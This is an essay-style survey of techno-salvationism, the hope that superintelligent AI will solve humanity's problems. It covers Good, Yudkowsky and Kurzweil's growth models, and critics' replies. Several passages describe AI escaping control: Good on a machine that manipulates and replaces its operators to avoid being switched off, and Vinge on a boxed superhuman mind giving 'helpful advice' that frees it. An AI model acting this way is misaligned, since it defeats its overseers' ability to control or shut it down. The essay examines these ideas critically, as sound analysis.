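# The hope that advanced AI will solve humanity's problems, and its critics

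## What the hope claims

The statistician Irving John Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." It is one of the plainest statements of the hope that advanced AI will solve humanity's problems. Writers, investors and company leaders have since offered many versions of this hope, in which a future machine intelligence rescues civilisation from war, disease, poverty, climate change and its own poor judgement. The view can be called techno-salvationism because it expects a technology to deliver humanity from problems that people cannot or will not solve themselves. Critics answer that most problems persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. They also argue that the hope is a religious belief expressed in technical terms, that it serves the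 people who spread it, and that it excuses everyone else from their own duties.

The dispute covers claims of very different strength. The claims that AI will help cure cancer and that humanity will die out without AI both reflect a high opinion of what the technology can do, but evidence that settles the first has little bearing on the second.

### The basic terms

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines artificial intelligence (AI) as the development of computer systems that can do tasks which typically require human intelligence, such as learning, solving problems and making decisions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about the threshold. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set it at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a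 well-educated adult" and built a score from ten abilities, each worth ten per cent, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new memories. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions because they measure generality against human beings, whose own abilities are not general.

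Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict economic effects. An AI with a full score would match one well-educated adult. The world already has many such adults, yet problems such as war persist. For AGI in this sense to solve these problems, it would have to run in many copies, work faster than people, or help build something more capable.

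Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. I. J. Good called it an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". From this definition he derived the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability that occurs when machines design better machines. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people and could produce a better machine than they could. Its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument implies that machines would keep improving, but how long each round would take and whether the gains would shrink from one round to the next are empirical questions that the definition doesn't settle.

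The singularity is a predicted point after which superhuman intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, is one of the idea's best-known proponents. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he noted that John von Neumann had already used the word, though apparently with normal technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity. He thought that inventions alone would not be enough, and that without such minds the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

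Alignment can mean either making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or making it pursue what is good. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers often disagree about what kind of thing they are trying to align. On one view, an AI is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Such an AI would help a general plan an invasion as reliably as it would help a doctor plan a vaccination campaign. Anyone who says that aligned AI will end war must therefore mean AI that pursues what is good, and then has to say whose idea of the good it would follow.

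### A diagnosis, an agent and a deliverance

Techno-salvationism holds that humanity lacks the ability or the will to solve its problems, and that a machine intelligence will do so instead. It promises deliverance from all or a large part of the human predicament, rather than from a single problem.

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher writes that several prominent forms of optimism about technology assume that human beings are fatally flawed and that only a process of technical improvement, running on its own momentum, can save them. Technology becomes "some kind of elemental force that will save us from ourselves". The supposed flaw can be a lack of ability or a lack of will. Where people lack the ability, as with a disease that nobody understands, the machine has to find something out. Where they lack the will, as with a war that both sides could stop tomorrow, it has to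 persuade people, broker a bargain between them, or take the decision out of their hands. An AI expected to end both cancer and war would need both kinds of power, and the second kind raises questions about consent that the first does not.

Most technologies need a human agent. A vaccine does nothing until a health service gives it to people. Danaher treats technology in general as a set of means to human ends, but allows that robots and AI may be better understood as substitutes for human agency. Techno-salvationism relies on that exception. The definition of superintelligence in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* even includes the potential to set its own goals.

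Critics first notice how broad the hope is. According to the interview *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, Adam Becker, a scientist turned author, describes a Silicon Valley ideology that treats technological salvation as the solution to all of humanity's problems. This breadth also makes the view hard to test, since a failure in one field can always be counted as a delayed success.

### Necessity, sufficiency and contribution

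Advocates of AI make three claims that are easy to confuse. The table lists each claim and the kind of evidence relevant to it.

| Claim | What it says | What would support it | What would tell against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Humanity will not survive or solve its gravest problems without advanced AI | Reasons to think that every other route fails, including better institutions, ordinary science and narrower machines | One workable route that does without advanced AI |
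| Sufficiency | Advanced AI, once built and working as intended, will solve those problems | Reasons to think that people will pay for, build and accept the answers the machine finds, or that it can bring this about itself | Grave problems that persist although people already know the remedy |
| Contribution | AI will help greatly, provided people and institutions also do their part | Measured gains in particular fields, against the same work done without AI | Gains that stay small even where people and institutions do their part |

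Let A be the arrival of advanced AI that works as intended, R the solution of humanity's gravest problems, and D people and institutions doing their part. The necessity claim is that P(R | not A), the probability of R if A does not happen, is close to zero. The sufficiency claim is that P(R | A) is close to one, whether or not D happens. The contribution claim is that P(R | A and D) is well above P(R | D and not A), which leaves open whether R is at all likely without D.

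Neither the necessity claim nor the sufficiency claim entails the other. A life raft may be necessary for surviving a shipwreck but not sufficient, since its passengers can still die of thirst. Evidence that AI contributes does not establish either claim. If AI discovered a hundred drugs, that would show that it can discover drugs, but not that chemists could never have found them, as the necessity claim requires. It would not show sufficiency either, because the drugs would have reached patients through trials, factories and clinics that people ran. The necessity claim is the hardest of the three to support directly, because if advanced AI arrives, nobody can observe the future without it.

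Danaher arranges optimism about technology on a similar scale. In the strongest form, technology is both necessary and sufficient for the good to prevail, and the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin. In the weakest form, technology is important but not decisive, and a narrow victory for the good is merely possible. Danaher concludes that the strong forms are not intellectually defensible, but that a modest form may be if it gives human agency a real part. This conclusion is about technology as a whole, so AI could still be an exception, but someone who holds the strong position about AI has to show that it is one.

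Statements of the hope differ in whether they present advanced AI as necessary or sufficient for solving humanity's problems. Good's opening sentence is a necessity claim, and the word "early" adds a deadline. His prediction that the machine would be "the last invention that man need make" leans towards sufficiency, at least for problems that inventions can solve. Necessity also appears in some versions of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Héctor Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, notes that longtermist reasoning can present the pursuit of AGI as necessary for humanity's long-term future, although it can equally motivate warnings about extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closer to sufficiency in a 2023 manifesto, quoted in The Conversation's *What is techno-optimism?*, which states the belief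 that there is "no material problem", whether "created by nature or by technology", that more technology cannot solve. This wording does not obviously cover problems that people create for one another, such as tyranny.

### Neighbouring views

Technological optimism is the broadest of the views that people confuse with this hope. Danaher defines it as the view that good outweighs bad, now or in the future, and that technology is a large part of the reason. The philosopher Peter Königs also describes a looser version, in which optimists believe only that technology makes the world better. Neither definition involves a rescuer. When the journalist Brad Stone asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, about climate change in 2019, Bezos replied that "you can invent your way out of any box". Danaher calls this a classic example of techno-optimism, and it relies on human inventors with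 passion and strong goals. Some optimists reject outright the salvationist diagnosis that people need saving from themselves. Steven Pinker argues that life has improved over the past 250 to 300 years on measures from childhood mortality to equal rights, and credits reason, science and humanism.

Transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death, often shares the gloom about the present. But it specifies a goal and leaves the means open, so a transhumanist may put all hope in gene therapy. A techno-salvationist may want peace and clean energy without seeking to end ageing or death.

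A technological fix is a technical remedy for a social problem that works without changing people's conduct or institutions. The physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised the term in the 1960s. In *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, Sætra and Selinger (2024) retell a favourite example of the engineer Howard Scott. Passengers were riding on the platforms of open streetcars and falling off. Bans and fines did little, but closed streetcars removed the danger without anyone having to persuade the passengers. Weinberg's reasoning, like techno-salvationism, starts from doubt that people will reform themselves. But a closed streetcar solves only one narrow problem, and one can judge it by whether passengers still fall off.

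Solutionism is the critic Evgeny Morozov's word for recasting complex social matters as problems with neat technical answers. Scholars disagree about how far it differs from the technological fix. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, a study of the Dutch contact-tracing app, finds important differences, while others treat the two as nearly the same. Sætra and Selinger distinguish them by how much social change they involve. A technological fix leaves habits and norms alone, while techno-solutionism aims to transform them. They cite Andreessen's claim that AI "will save the world" as an example of high hopes for such a transformation. Their definition also provides the best reason to distinguish solutionism from techno-salvationism. They describe solutionism as resting on confidence in human reason and in "our capacity to find and implement" ways past obstacles. Techno-salvationists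 lack that confidence, at least about the gravest problems, and trust the machine instead.

A rarer, similar-sounding term is technosaviourism. In *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers*, Khan, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025) define it as the belief that technologies can solve major social problems. They add that people who hold this belief often also think that those who control the technology know what is best for society and should make the major changes in place of governments. This second belief is about who should hold power, and someone could expect AI to solve major social problems while still wanting an elected government to control it.

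### Four test cases

Suppose an AI system finds a new drug, and its makers claim to have helped with one problem. They need not believe that chemists would have failed without the system, and they still depend on doctors and regulators. However good the drug is, their claim is not techno-salvationism, because they do not claim that AI will solve humanity's problems in general.

A company that promises an end to all disease goes much further, though how far depends on the wording. "Our AI will help scientists end disease" is a large contribution claim. "Our AI will end disease" is a sufficiency claim confined to medicine, and it commits the company to more than discovery, because some people die of illnesses that medicine can already treat. Neither sentence implies that disease would last forever without AI. The promise has an agent and a very broad deliverance, so it is a borderline case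 of techno-salvationism. It becomes a clear case if the company also promises to end poverty and war.

An imaginary government might expect AI to let it miss its climate target safely. This government could meet the target but prefers not to, so the diagnosis concerns will. It makes no necessity claim, because it knows of another route. It does need the sufficiency claim, at least for climate change. A contribution claim cannot support the policy, because it holds only if people and institutions do their part, and the government plans not to. *Climate futures*, a study of how scientists talk about collapse and transformation, quotes a biologist who hopes that technology can counteract climate change, admits to knowing of "literature saying that is not enough", and trusts companies' greed more than their altruism to drive the work. Such a hope gives a government reason to fund research, but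 missing the target would be safe only if technology were enough. Because the government expects this of AI for only one problem, it is using a techno-salvationist style of reasoning without holding the whole view.

The last case is a person who fears AI but also thinks it is our only chance. To use invented figures, this person might put humanity's chance of lasting another thousand years at 1 per cent without superintelligence and 30 per cent with it. This position is coherent. It combines a nearly pure necessity claim with the expectation that the attempt will probably fail. The person may even accept the sufficiency claim, which covers only AI that works as intended, but doubt that anyone will build such AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky has held both great fears and great hopes. He is now among the best-known people warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, but his ambitions for humanity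 have also included "[p]erfect health, immortality", a phrase Henry Farrell (2025) quotes from Becker's book in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Techno-salvationists in the full sense predict that the rescue will come, whereas the fearful believer claims only that no other rescue is available. Good's claim in 1965 was similarly limited, since he wrote about what survival depends on without promising that humanity will survive.

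## Good and Yudkowsky: two early advocates who changed their minds

I. J. Good once believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, but by 1998 he suspected that the machine would cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky urged people in 1996 to reach the singularity as fast as possible, and now wants the world to stop building superintelligence. Both men continued to believe that machines could become far more intelligent than humans, but they changed their minds, for different reasons, about what would follow.

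### Utopia or extermination

On 17 December 1958 Good, who then worked for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service, gave a lecture on the perceptron at IBM's research centre in New York State. The perceptron was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons that would learn to tell shapes apart without precise programming. Good's assessment of Rosenblatt in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) was mixed. He wrote that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and he listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions. But he favoured more work of this kind. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years.

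Near the end, Good predicted that once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

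Good therefore treated a machine's ability and aims as separate matters from the start. He did not yet claim that humanity needed the machine, and he worried about the speed of the change. He suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared a critical size, so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He valued simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

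In 1962 Good edited *The Scientist Speculates* and wrote a chapter for it on the social implications of artificial intelligence. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes a passage in which Good expected machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, which they would need to do "to compensate for the problems created by their own existence". Eliminating disease would cause overpopulation, and designing efficient robots would cause unemployment. This complicates the sufficiency claim, because each success creates new problems for someone to solve. Good's machines also only make suggestions, which a government could ignore.

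### The argument of 1965

Good developed his most famous paper from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. People would therefore never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, he concluded, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat observes that people who quote this passage frequently omit the proviso. Good omitted it himself in the conclusions of the same paper, where he calls the machine "the last invention that man need make". Yet the argument for a happy outcome depends on the proviso. Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it. But a hostile machine could recommend a method that didn't work, so people could rely on its instructions only if it was already trustworthy. The proviso therefore assumes much of the control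 that the instructions are meant to provide.

The argument also assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but replied that if people could build one, they could probably make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. He offered no calculation to support this. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

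Good tried to calculate what the machine would be worth. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would spend more than about a "millikeynes", or £100 million, on building it. Since a millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify the expense.

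Good added, however, that the "sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. Suppose a working machine turns out well with probability *g*, is worth *V* if it does, and causes a loss *L* if it does not. Its expected value is then *gV* − (1 − *g*)*L*. If *L* is as large as *V*, this is positive only when *g* is above one half, however large *V* is.

Good gave much less support for his claim that humanity needed an ultraintelligent machine to survive than for his claim that such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion. After the opening sentence about survival, he went straight to what designers would need to know about the brain, and most of the paper is about memory, meaning and information retrieval. When he discussed the machine's value, he wrote that it would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". He did not say there what threatened survival,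 or why better institutions and ordinary science would not be enough. He wrote only that the machines "might" be able to solve the social problems they created, as well as those due to "microbes and men".

### Codebreaking, the bomb and the perceptron

Barrat looks for the missing reasons in Good's life. During the Second World War Good worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, where he was Alan Turing's chief statistician for much of the war and a main user of Colossus, an early electronic computer. Barrat reasons that if a machine could help save the world in the 1940s, Good might well have expected a more intelligent one to solve humanity's problems in the 1960s. He describes this as a link "in my mind" and concedes that no "straight conceptual line" runs from Bletchley Park to the intelligence explosion.

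Barrat also infers that Good hoped for better thinking because he feared the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. The dates support only part of this. The Cuban missile crisis was in October 1962, the same month as the first talk behind the paper, but Barrat also lists the assassination of President Kennedy, which came seven months after Good finished his first draft. Nicholas Carr, a writer on technology, also places Good "in the shadow of the bomb" in *The last invention*. The best evidence is from 1998, when Good described the survival sentence as his words "during the Cold War", which connects it with the period but not with any particular danger.

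The evidence that early neural networks influenced Good is stronger. In 1996 he told a former pupil, David Banks, that artificial neural networks had moved him to write the paper, and the paper itself predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Barrat writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960 and that the idea of an intelligence explosion emerged two years later, but Good had already discussed both the perceptron and the explosion in his December 1958 lecture. When discussing the explosion, Good also cited a book review he had published in 1951, six years before Rosenblatt built the perceptron. Neural networks may have persuaded him that the machine was feasible, but he seems to have already had the idea of the explosion.

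### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good's worries grew more specific over the next two decades. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He still had hopes for computers in politics, and mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes Good's 1970 answer to people who thought they could simply switch the machine off. He said it could recommend its own operators, arrange good pay for them, and later replace them with robots. He thought people would have to watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

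According to lukeprog, Good considered in 1982 whether to build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of philosophy, including those that stood in the way of designing an ethical machine. This raises the same difficulty as the 1965 proviso, because people would need to trust the machine's answer about ethics before they knew whether it was ethical.

The clearest change came in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, his friend and long-time assistant Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat. In it, Good quotes his sentence about the survival of man and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines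 from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

With the new word, the sentence means that human extinction depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. It suggests that people might survive if nobody built one, which is the opposite of the necessity claim. Good had recognised the possibility of extermination since 1958, but he said then that the outcome would depend on the machines and the aims people gave them. Now he blamed rivalry between countries, which would stop any of them from holding back. If Barrat is right, a similar rivalry, the arms race, had earlier made Good want the machine. The note is only a few sentences long, and Good argued for his new suspicion no more fully than he had for the original claim.

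### Yudkowsky's hurry

Yudkowsky took up the idea of the singularity after reading Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from September 1998, he recalls borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library and reading that history would reach a point where "extrapolation breaks down". He thought Vinge was right and decided on the spot to devote his life to the singularity. Within months he had published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced it to a mailing list in November 1996, when he was seventeen. The essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" was to "[g]et to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

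*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduces the essay's opening, which is about the speed of computers. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' work takes one year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. The calculation works only if everything needed to make a faster computer speeds up along with the thinking. If building a chip factory took at least six months, no doubling that required a new factory could take less time than that.

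Yudkowsky also wrote in the essay that problems are hard only for minds at "a certain level of intelligence", and that a large enough increase in intelligence would make all of them obvious. This is a very strong form of the sufficiency claim, since it implies that every problem is a matter of ability. But he also wanted to show the "utter incomprehensibility" of smarter-than-human minds, and thought it was futile to discuss life after the singularity. If nobody can foresee what such minds will do, their power alone is not a reason to hurry to create them.

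In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out to build a "seed AI", a program that would begin below human intelligence and repeatedly redesign itself until it surpassed people. He set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005. One reason he gave for hurrying was that he considered nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He wanted a superhuman mind in place before a war fought with nanotechnology could do so. He advised supporters to oppose regulation of AI or, if that failed, to evade it, and considered moving the project to Australia or China.

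Yudkowsky thus named a threat and gave a reason why the machine must come early, both of which Good had left out. Naming a threat also made the claim testable. The year 2010 passed with neither a superhuman AI nor a nanotechnological war, and humanity survived. This counts against his deadline, although it cannot show that humanity will never need such a machine.

The other reason was the reward. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and works to do so. At best, the singularity would bring "the true Utopia", with freedom from pain and endless growth for every human being, and life "without bound, without end". Ray Kurzweil later offered a similar prospect to a much larger public. Yudkowsky still needed a reason to think that an incomprehensible mind would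 give people any of this.

### Why he gave it up

Yudkowsky's early hope rested on a belief about morality, which he later described in a series of essays on his own mistakes, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). When he was young, people told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was denial, because he had used his intelligence to construct his own code of ethics, and nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that a superintelligence would have to be supremely moral.

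By 1997 Yudkowsky had turned this intuition into an argument he meant to be inescapable. If real moral values exist, a superintelligence will discover them and do what is right. If they do not, a world in which an AI has killed everyone is no worse than the present one. Either way, nobody has a moral reason against building a superintelligence.

He came to reject the first half in the early 2000s. Suppose one superintelligence always does what is right, and a second is identical except for a small change in what it tries to bring about. The second is just as capable, and may know just as well what people call right, but it acts differently. Its intelligence gives it no reason to correct the change, because it judges corrections by the aims it already has. The second half is also weak, because even if no moral law binds every possible mind, people still care whether they and their children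 live, and an AI that killed them would destroy what they care about.

Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. By April 2001 he saw extinction as a real possibility, but was still prepared to accept it if a better mind approved. In that month's revision of the *Principles*, he recalled having been "sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still rated this "probably true", but marked as "unknown" whether such an ethics would involve kindness and love. He accepted that superintelligences with no particular fondness for people might break them up into "spare atoms", but added that in that case perhaps the machines would be right and humanity wrong.

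In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky explains how he later came to think of intelligence as "squeezing the future into a constrained region", that is, making a few of the many possible outcomes happen. He prefers this to saying that intelligence achieves goals, because people who hear the word "goal" picture an agent that wants things as they do. By the newer definition, a more intelligent system steers events more powerfully, but it could steer them anywhere, including toward outcomes with no human beings.

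### What each kept and what each dropped

Both men kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, and neither decided that he had overrated what machines might become able to do. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's account of the explosion, then states that the Singularity Institute aims to reduce the risk that it ends in catastrophe. Yudkowsky had proposed the institute in 1999 as a way of reaching the singularity sooner. Because both men still expected so much of the technology, they had more to fear once they doubted that anyone would control the machines.

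Good and Yudkowsky changed their minds for different reasons. Good lost confidence in the people who would build the machine. He had never believed that intelligence brings good aims with it, and had said much the same at IBM in 1958, so little in Yudkowsky's discovery would have been new to him. Good's objection holds even if engineers know how to make a superintelligence safe, because a country that fears losing a race may not wait for them. Yudkowsky's objection would apply even to a single careful builder with no rivals, who could still fail by assuming that a clever enough machine will work out what is right.

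Although neither change of mind refutes the sufficiency claim, which concerns only AI that works as intended, both undermine the case for building advanced AI quickly. If people can build it before they can control it, building it sooner makes a good outcome less likely. Some advocates reply that humanity needs AI to deal with other dangers, including those of AI itself, but that also requires AI that people can trust.

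Yudkowsky has kept more of the original hope than Good expressed in his short note, where he mentions no alternative to a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky has said that a sane world would stop developing advanced AI and work on making people more intelligent, which he thinks has a chance of going right. He would make an exception for AI that deals only with biology. So he still believes that humanity needs more intelligence, but he no longer thinks it must come from a superintelligent machine.

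Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence could have bad aims does not establish that disaster is nearly certain, because people might still succeed in giving it good ones. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes this reply in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Schwitzgebel agrees that superintelligence would bring a significant chance of human extinction, but thinks that people might design it to be humble, cautious and "multilateral". He also suggests that superintelligent machines might be humanity's worthy descendants and preserve much of what is worth preserving. Yudkowsky himself was prepared to accept something close to this in 2001.

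## Kurzweil's case: accelerating progress as the end of disease, scarcity and death

Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay gave the singularity its present meaning, thought it was at least as dangerous as it was promising. In the essay, republished by The Decoder, he predicted that people could create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" soon after. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

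Vinge did not think anyone could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which banned the work would only let another get there first. He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years, as the prisoners experienced time, they would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Strict rules built into the machine's mind would make it less able, so competitors would prefer machines without them. Vinge suspected that human extinction might not be the worst possible result, given how people treat animals.

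He described a best case, in which humans become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows. Even this troubled him, because a mind that never grew would resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might feel little for the person it had once been.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also predicted runaway progress, but he presented it as good news. He built the first reading machine for the blind and has worked on AI at Google since 2012, as Hopewell (2026) recounts in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he called the singularity "the goal of our civilization". He expected people to merge with the new intelligence, so that it would still be human. In Vinge's account, runaway progress starts when superhuman minds take over the work. Kurzweil thought progress had been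 accelerating since the first cells, which is why he believed he could put dates on its future course.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil starts from the idea that evolution, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to create the next. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, then used those computers to design better ones. The better the tools, the faster they improve, so growth is exponential. Any method eventually reaches its limit, as transistors will when they are a few atoms wide, but Kurzweil expects another method to take over each time, so that their S-shaped curves together form one continuing exponential.

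Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, which spanned five successive technologies, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. The graph was logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would have made a straight line, but the points curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000.

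To explain this he offered a small mathematical model:

V = C₁W

W = C₂ ∫₀ᵗ V dt

V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, t is time, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge accumulate at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they mean that knowledge grows in proportion to itself, provided there is some to start with, and this gives ordinary exponential growth:

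V = Cₐ · C_b^(C_c t)

Here Cₐ, C_b and C_c are again constants, and the doubling time never changes. To make it shrink, Kurzweil added N, the amount of money spent on computing, which also grows exponentially:

N = C₄^(C₅ t)

W = C₂ ∫₀ᵗ N V dt

Knowledge now grows at a percentage rate that itself rises exponentially. This is what Kurzweil means by a "double" exponential. The solution he printed, V = Cₐ · (C_b^(C_c t))^(C_d t), is weaker than that. It simplifies to a constant raised to a multiple of t², so the growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of multiplying. His assumptions do lead to a true double exponential, and so does the curve he fitted to the 49 machines, where y is the year:

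calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for the year 2000. Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection. He extended the curve and projected that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as one human brain around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049.

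The model depends heavily on the equation V = C₁W. Kurzweil considered it conservative, because separate inventions multiply one another's effects. But if each addition to knowledge improves computers even slightly less than the one before, so that V grows as W raised to a power below one, rapidly growing investment produces only ordinary exponential growth rather than a double exponential. Without growing investment, progress is slower still.

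### Twenty thousand years in a century

For progress in general, Kurzweil relied on the rate of "paradigm shifts", a much looser quantity than computing power per dollar, which can be measured. He said this rate was doubling about every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

The figure is easy to reproduce. If people progress at twice that rate throughout the first decade, at four times the rate in the second, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, the century contains

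10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress.

The same method yields his claim that a hundred years of progress would take only 25, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. It also gives about 20 years for the whole twentieth century, which is the figure in a selection of his essays, *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020). If the rate rose smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the total for the twenty-first century would be about 14,800 years instead of 20,460.

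A change in the doubling time matters far more. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the century would bring 1,240 years of progress. Kurzweil based the ten-year figure on a broad reading of history, in which the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the previous nine centuries, and the first twenty years of the twentieth saw more than all of the nineteenth. Many historians might accept that as an impression, but we have no unit for adding up the wheel, the printing press and the World Wide Web, so nobody can check whether the rate doubles in ten years, in twenty, or at all.

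### From faster computers to the end of death

Kurzweil connects cheap computing to cures by arguing that one field after another turns into an information technology and then improves at the speed of computers. He applied this argument to medicine while discussing his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He said Moderna used simulations to sort through several billion possibilities in two days and arrived at its covid vaccine. Scientists had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins before the AI system AlphaFold 2 produced 200 million. He concluded that researchers would go through "all kinds of diseases using simulated biology". In a lecture reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he forecast that simulated "digital trials" would replace trials on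 people.

Both examples concern the early part of the work. Testing Moderna's vaccine in volunteers still took most of 2020. AlphaFold's protein shapes are predictions that vary in reliability, although Kurzweil described them as exactly correct.

He expects faster medical progress to lead to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of progress adds at least a year to the remaining life expectancy of people who look after their health. In 2024 Kurzweil estimated that a year of progress added about four months. He predicted that the gain would reach twelve months between 2029 and 2035, and has since settled on about 2032. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), his book claims that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. Accidents and new diseases would still kill people, and he told Jefferson Public Radio (2025), "I don't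 guarantee immortality."

Kurzweil's case for an end to poverty and scarcity relies on falling costs. In 2001 he described nanotechnology as the inevitable result of a long trend towards smaller machines, and he expected all the trends he charted to keep pushing prices down. More recently he has pointed to solar power, since the sunlight reaching the Earth carries 10,000 times the energy that people need.

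The last step is for people to merge with computers. Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s, robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers in the cloud. He predicts that this will expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, which is what he now means by the singularity. In a text published by Fortune, he adds that people will be able to back up their minds as they back up their files. The merger is also his answer to Vinge, because people who have become superhuman have less reason to fear superhuman minds.

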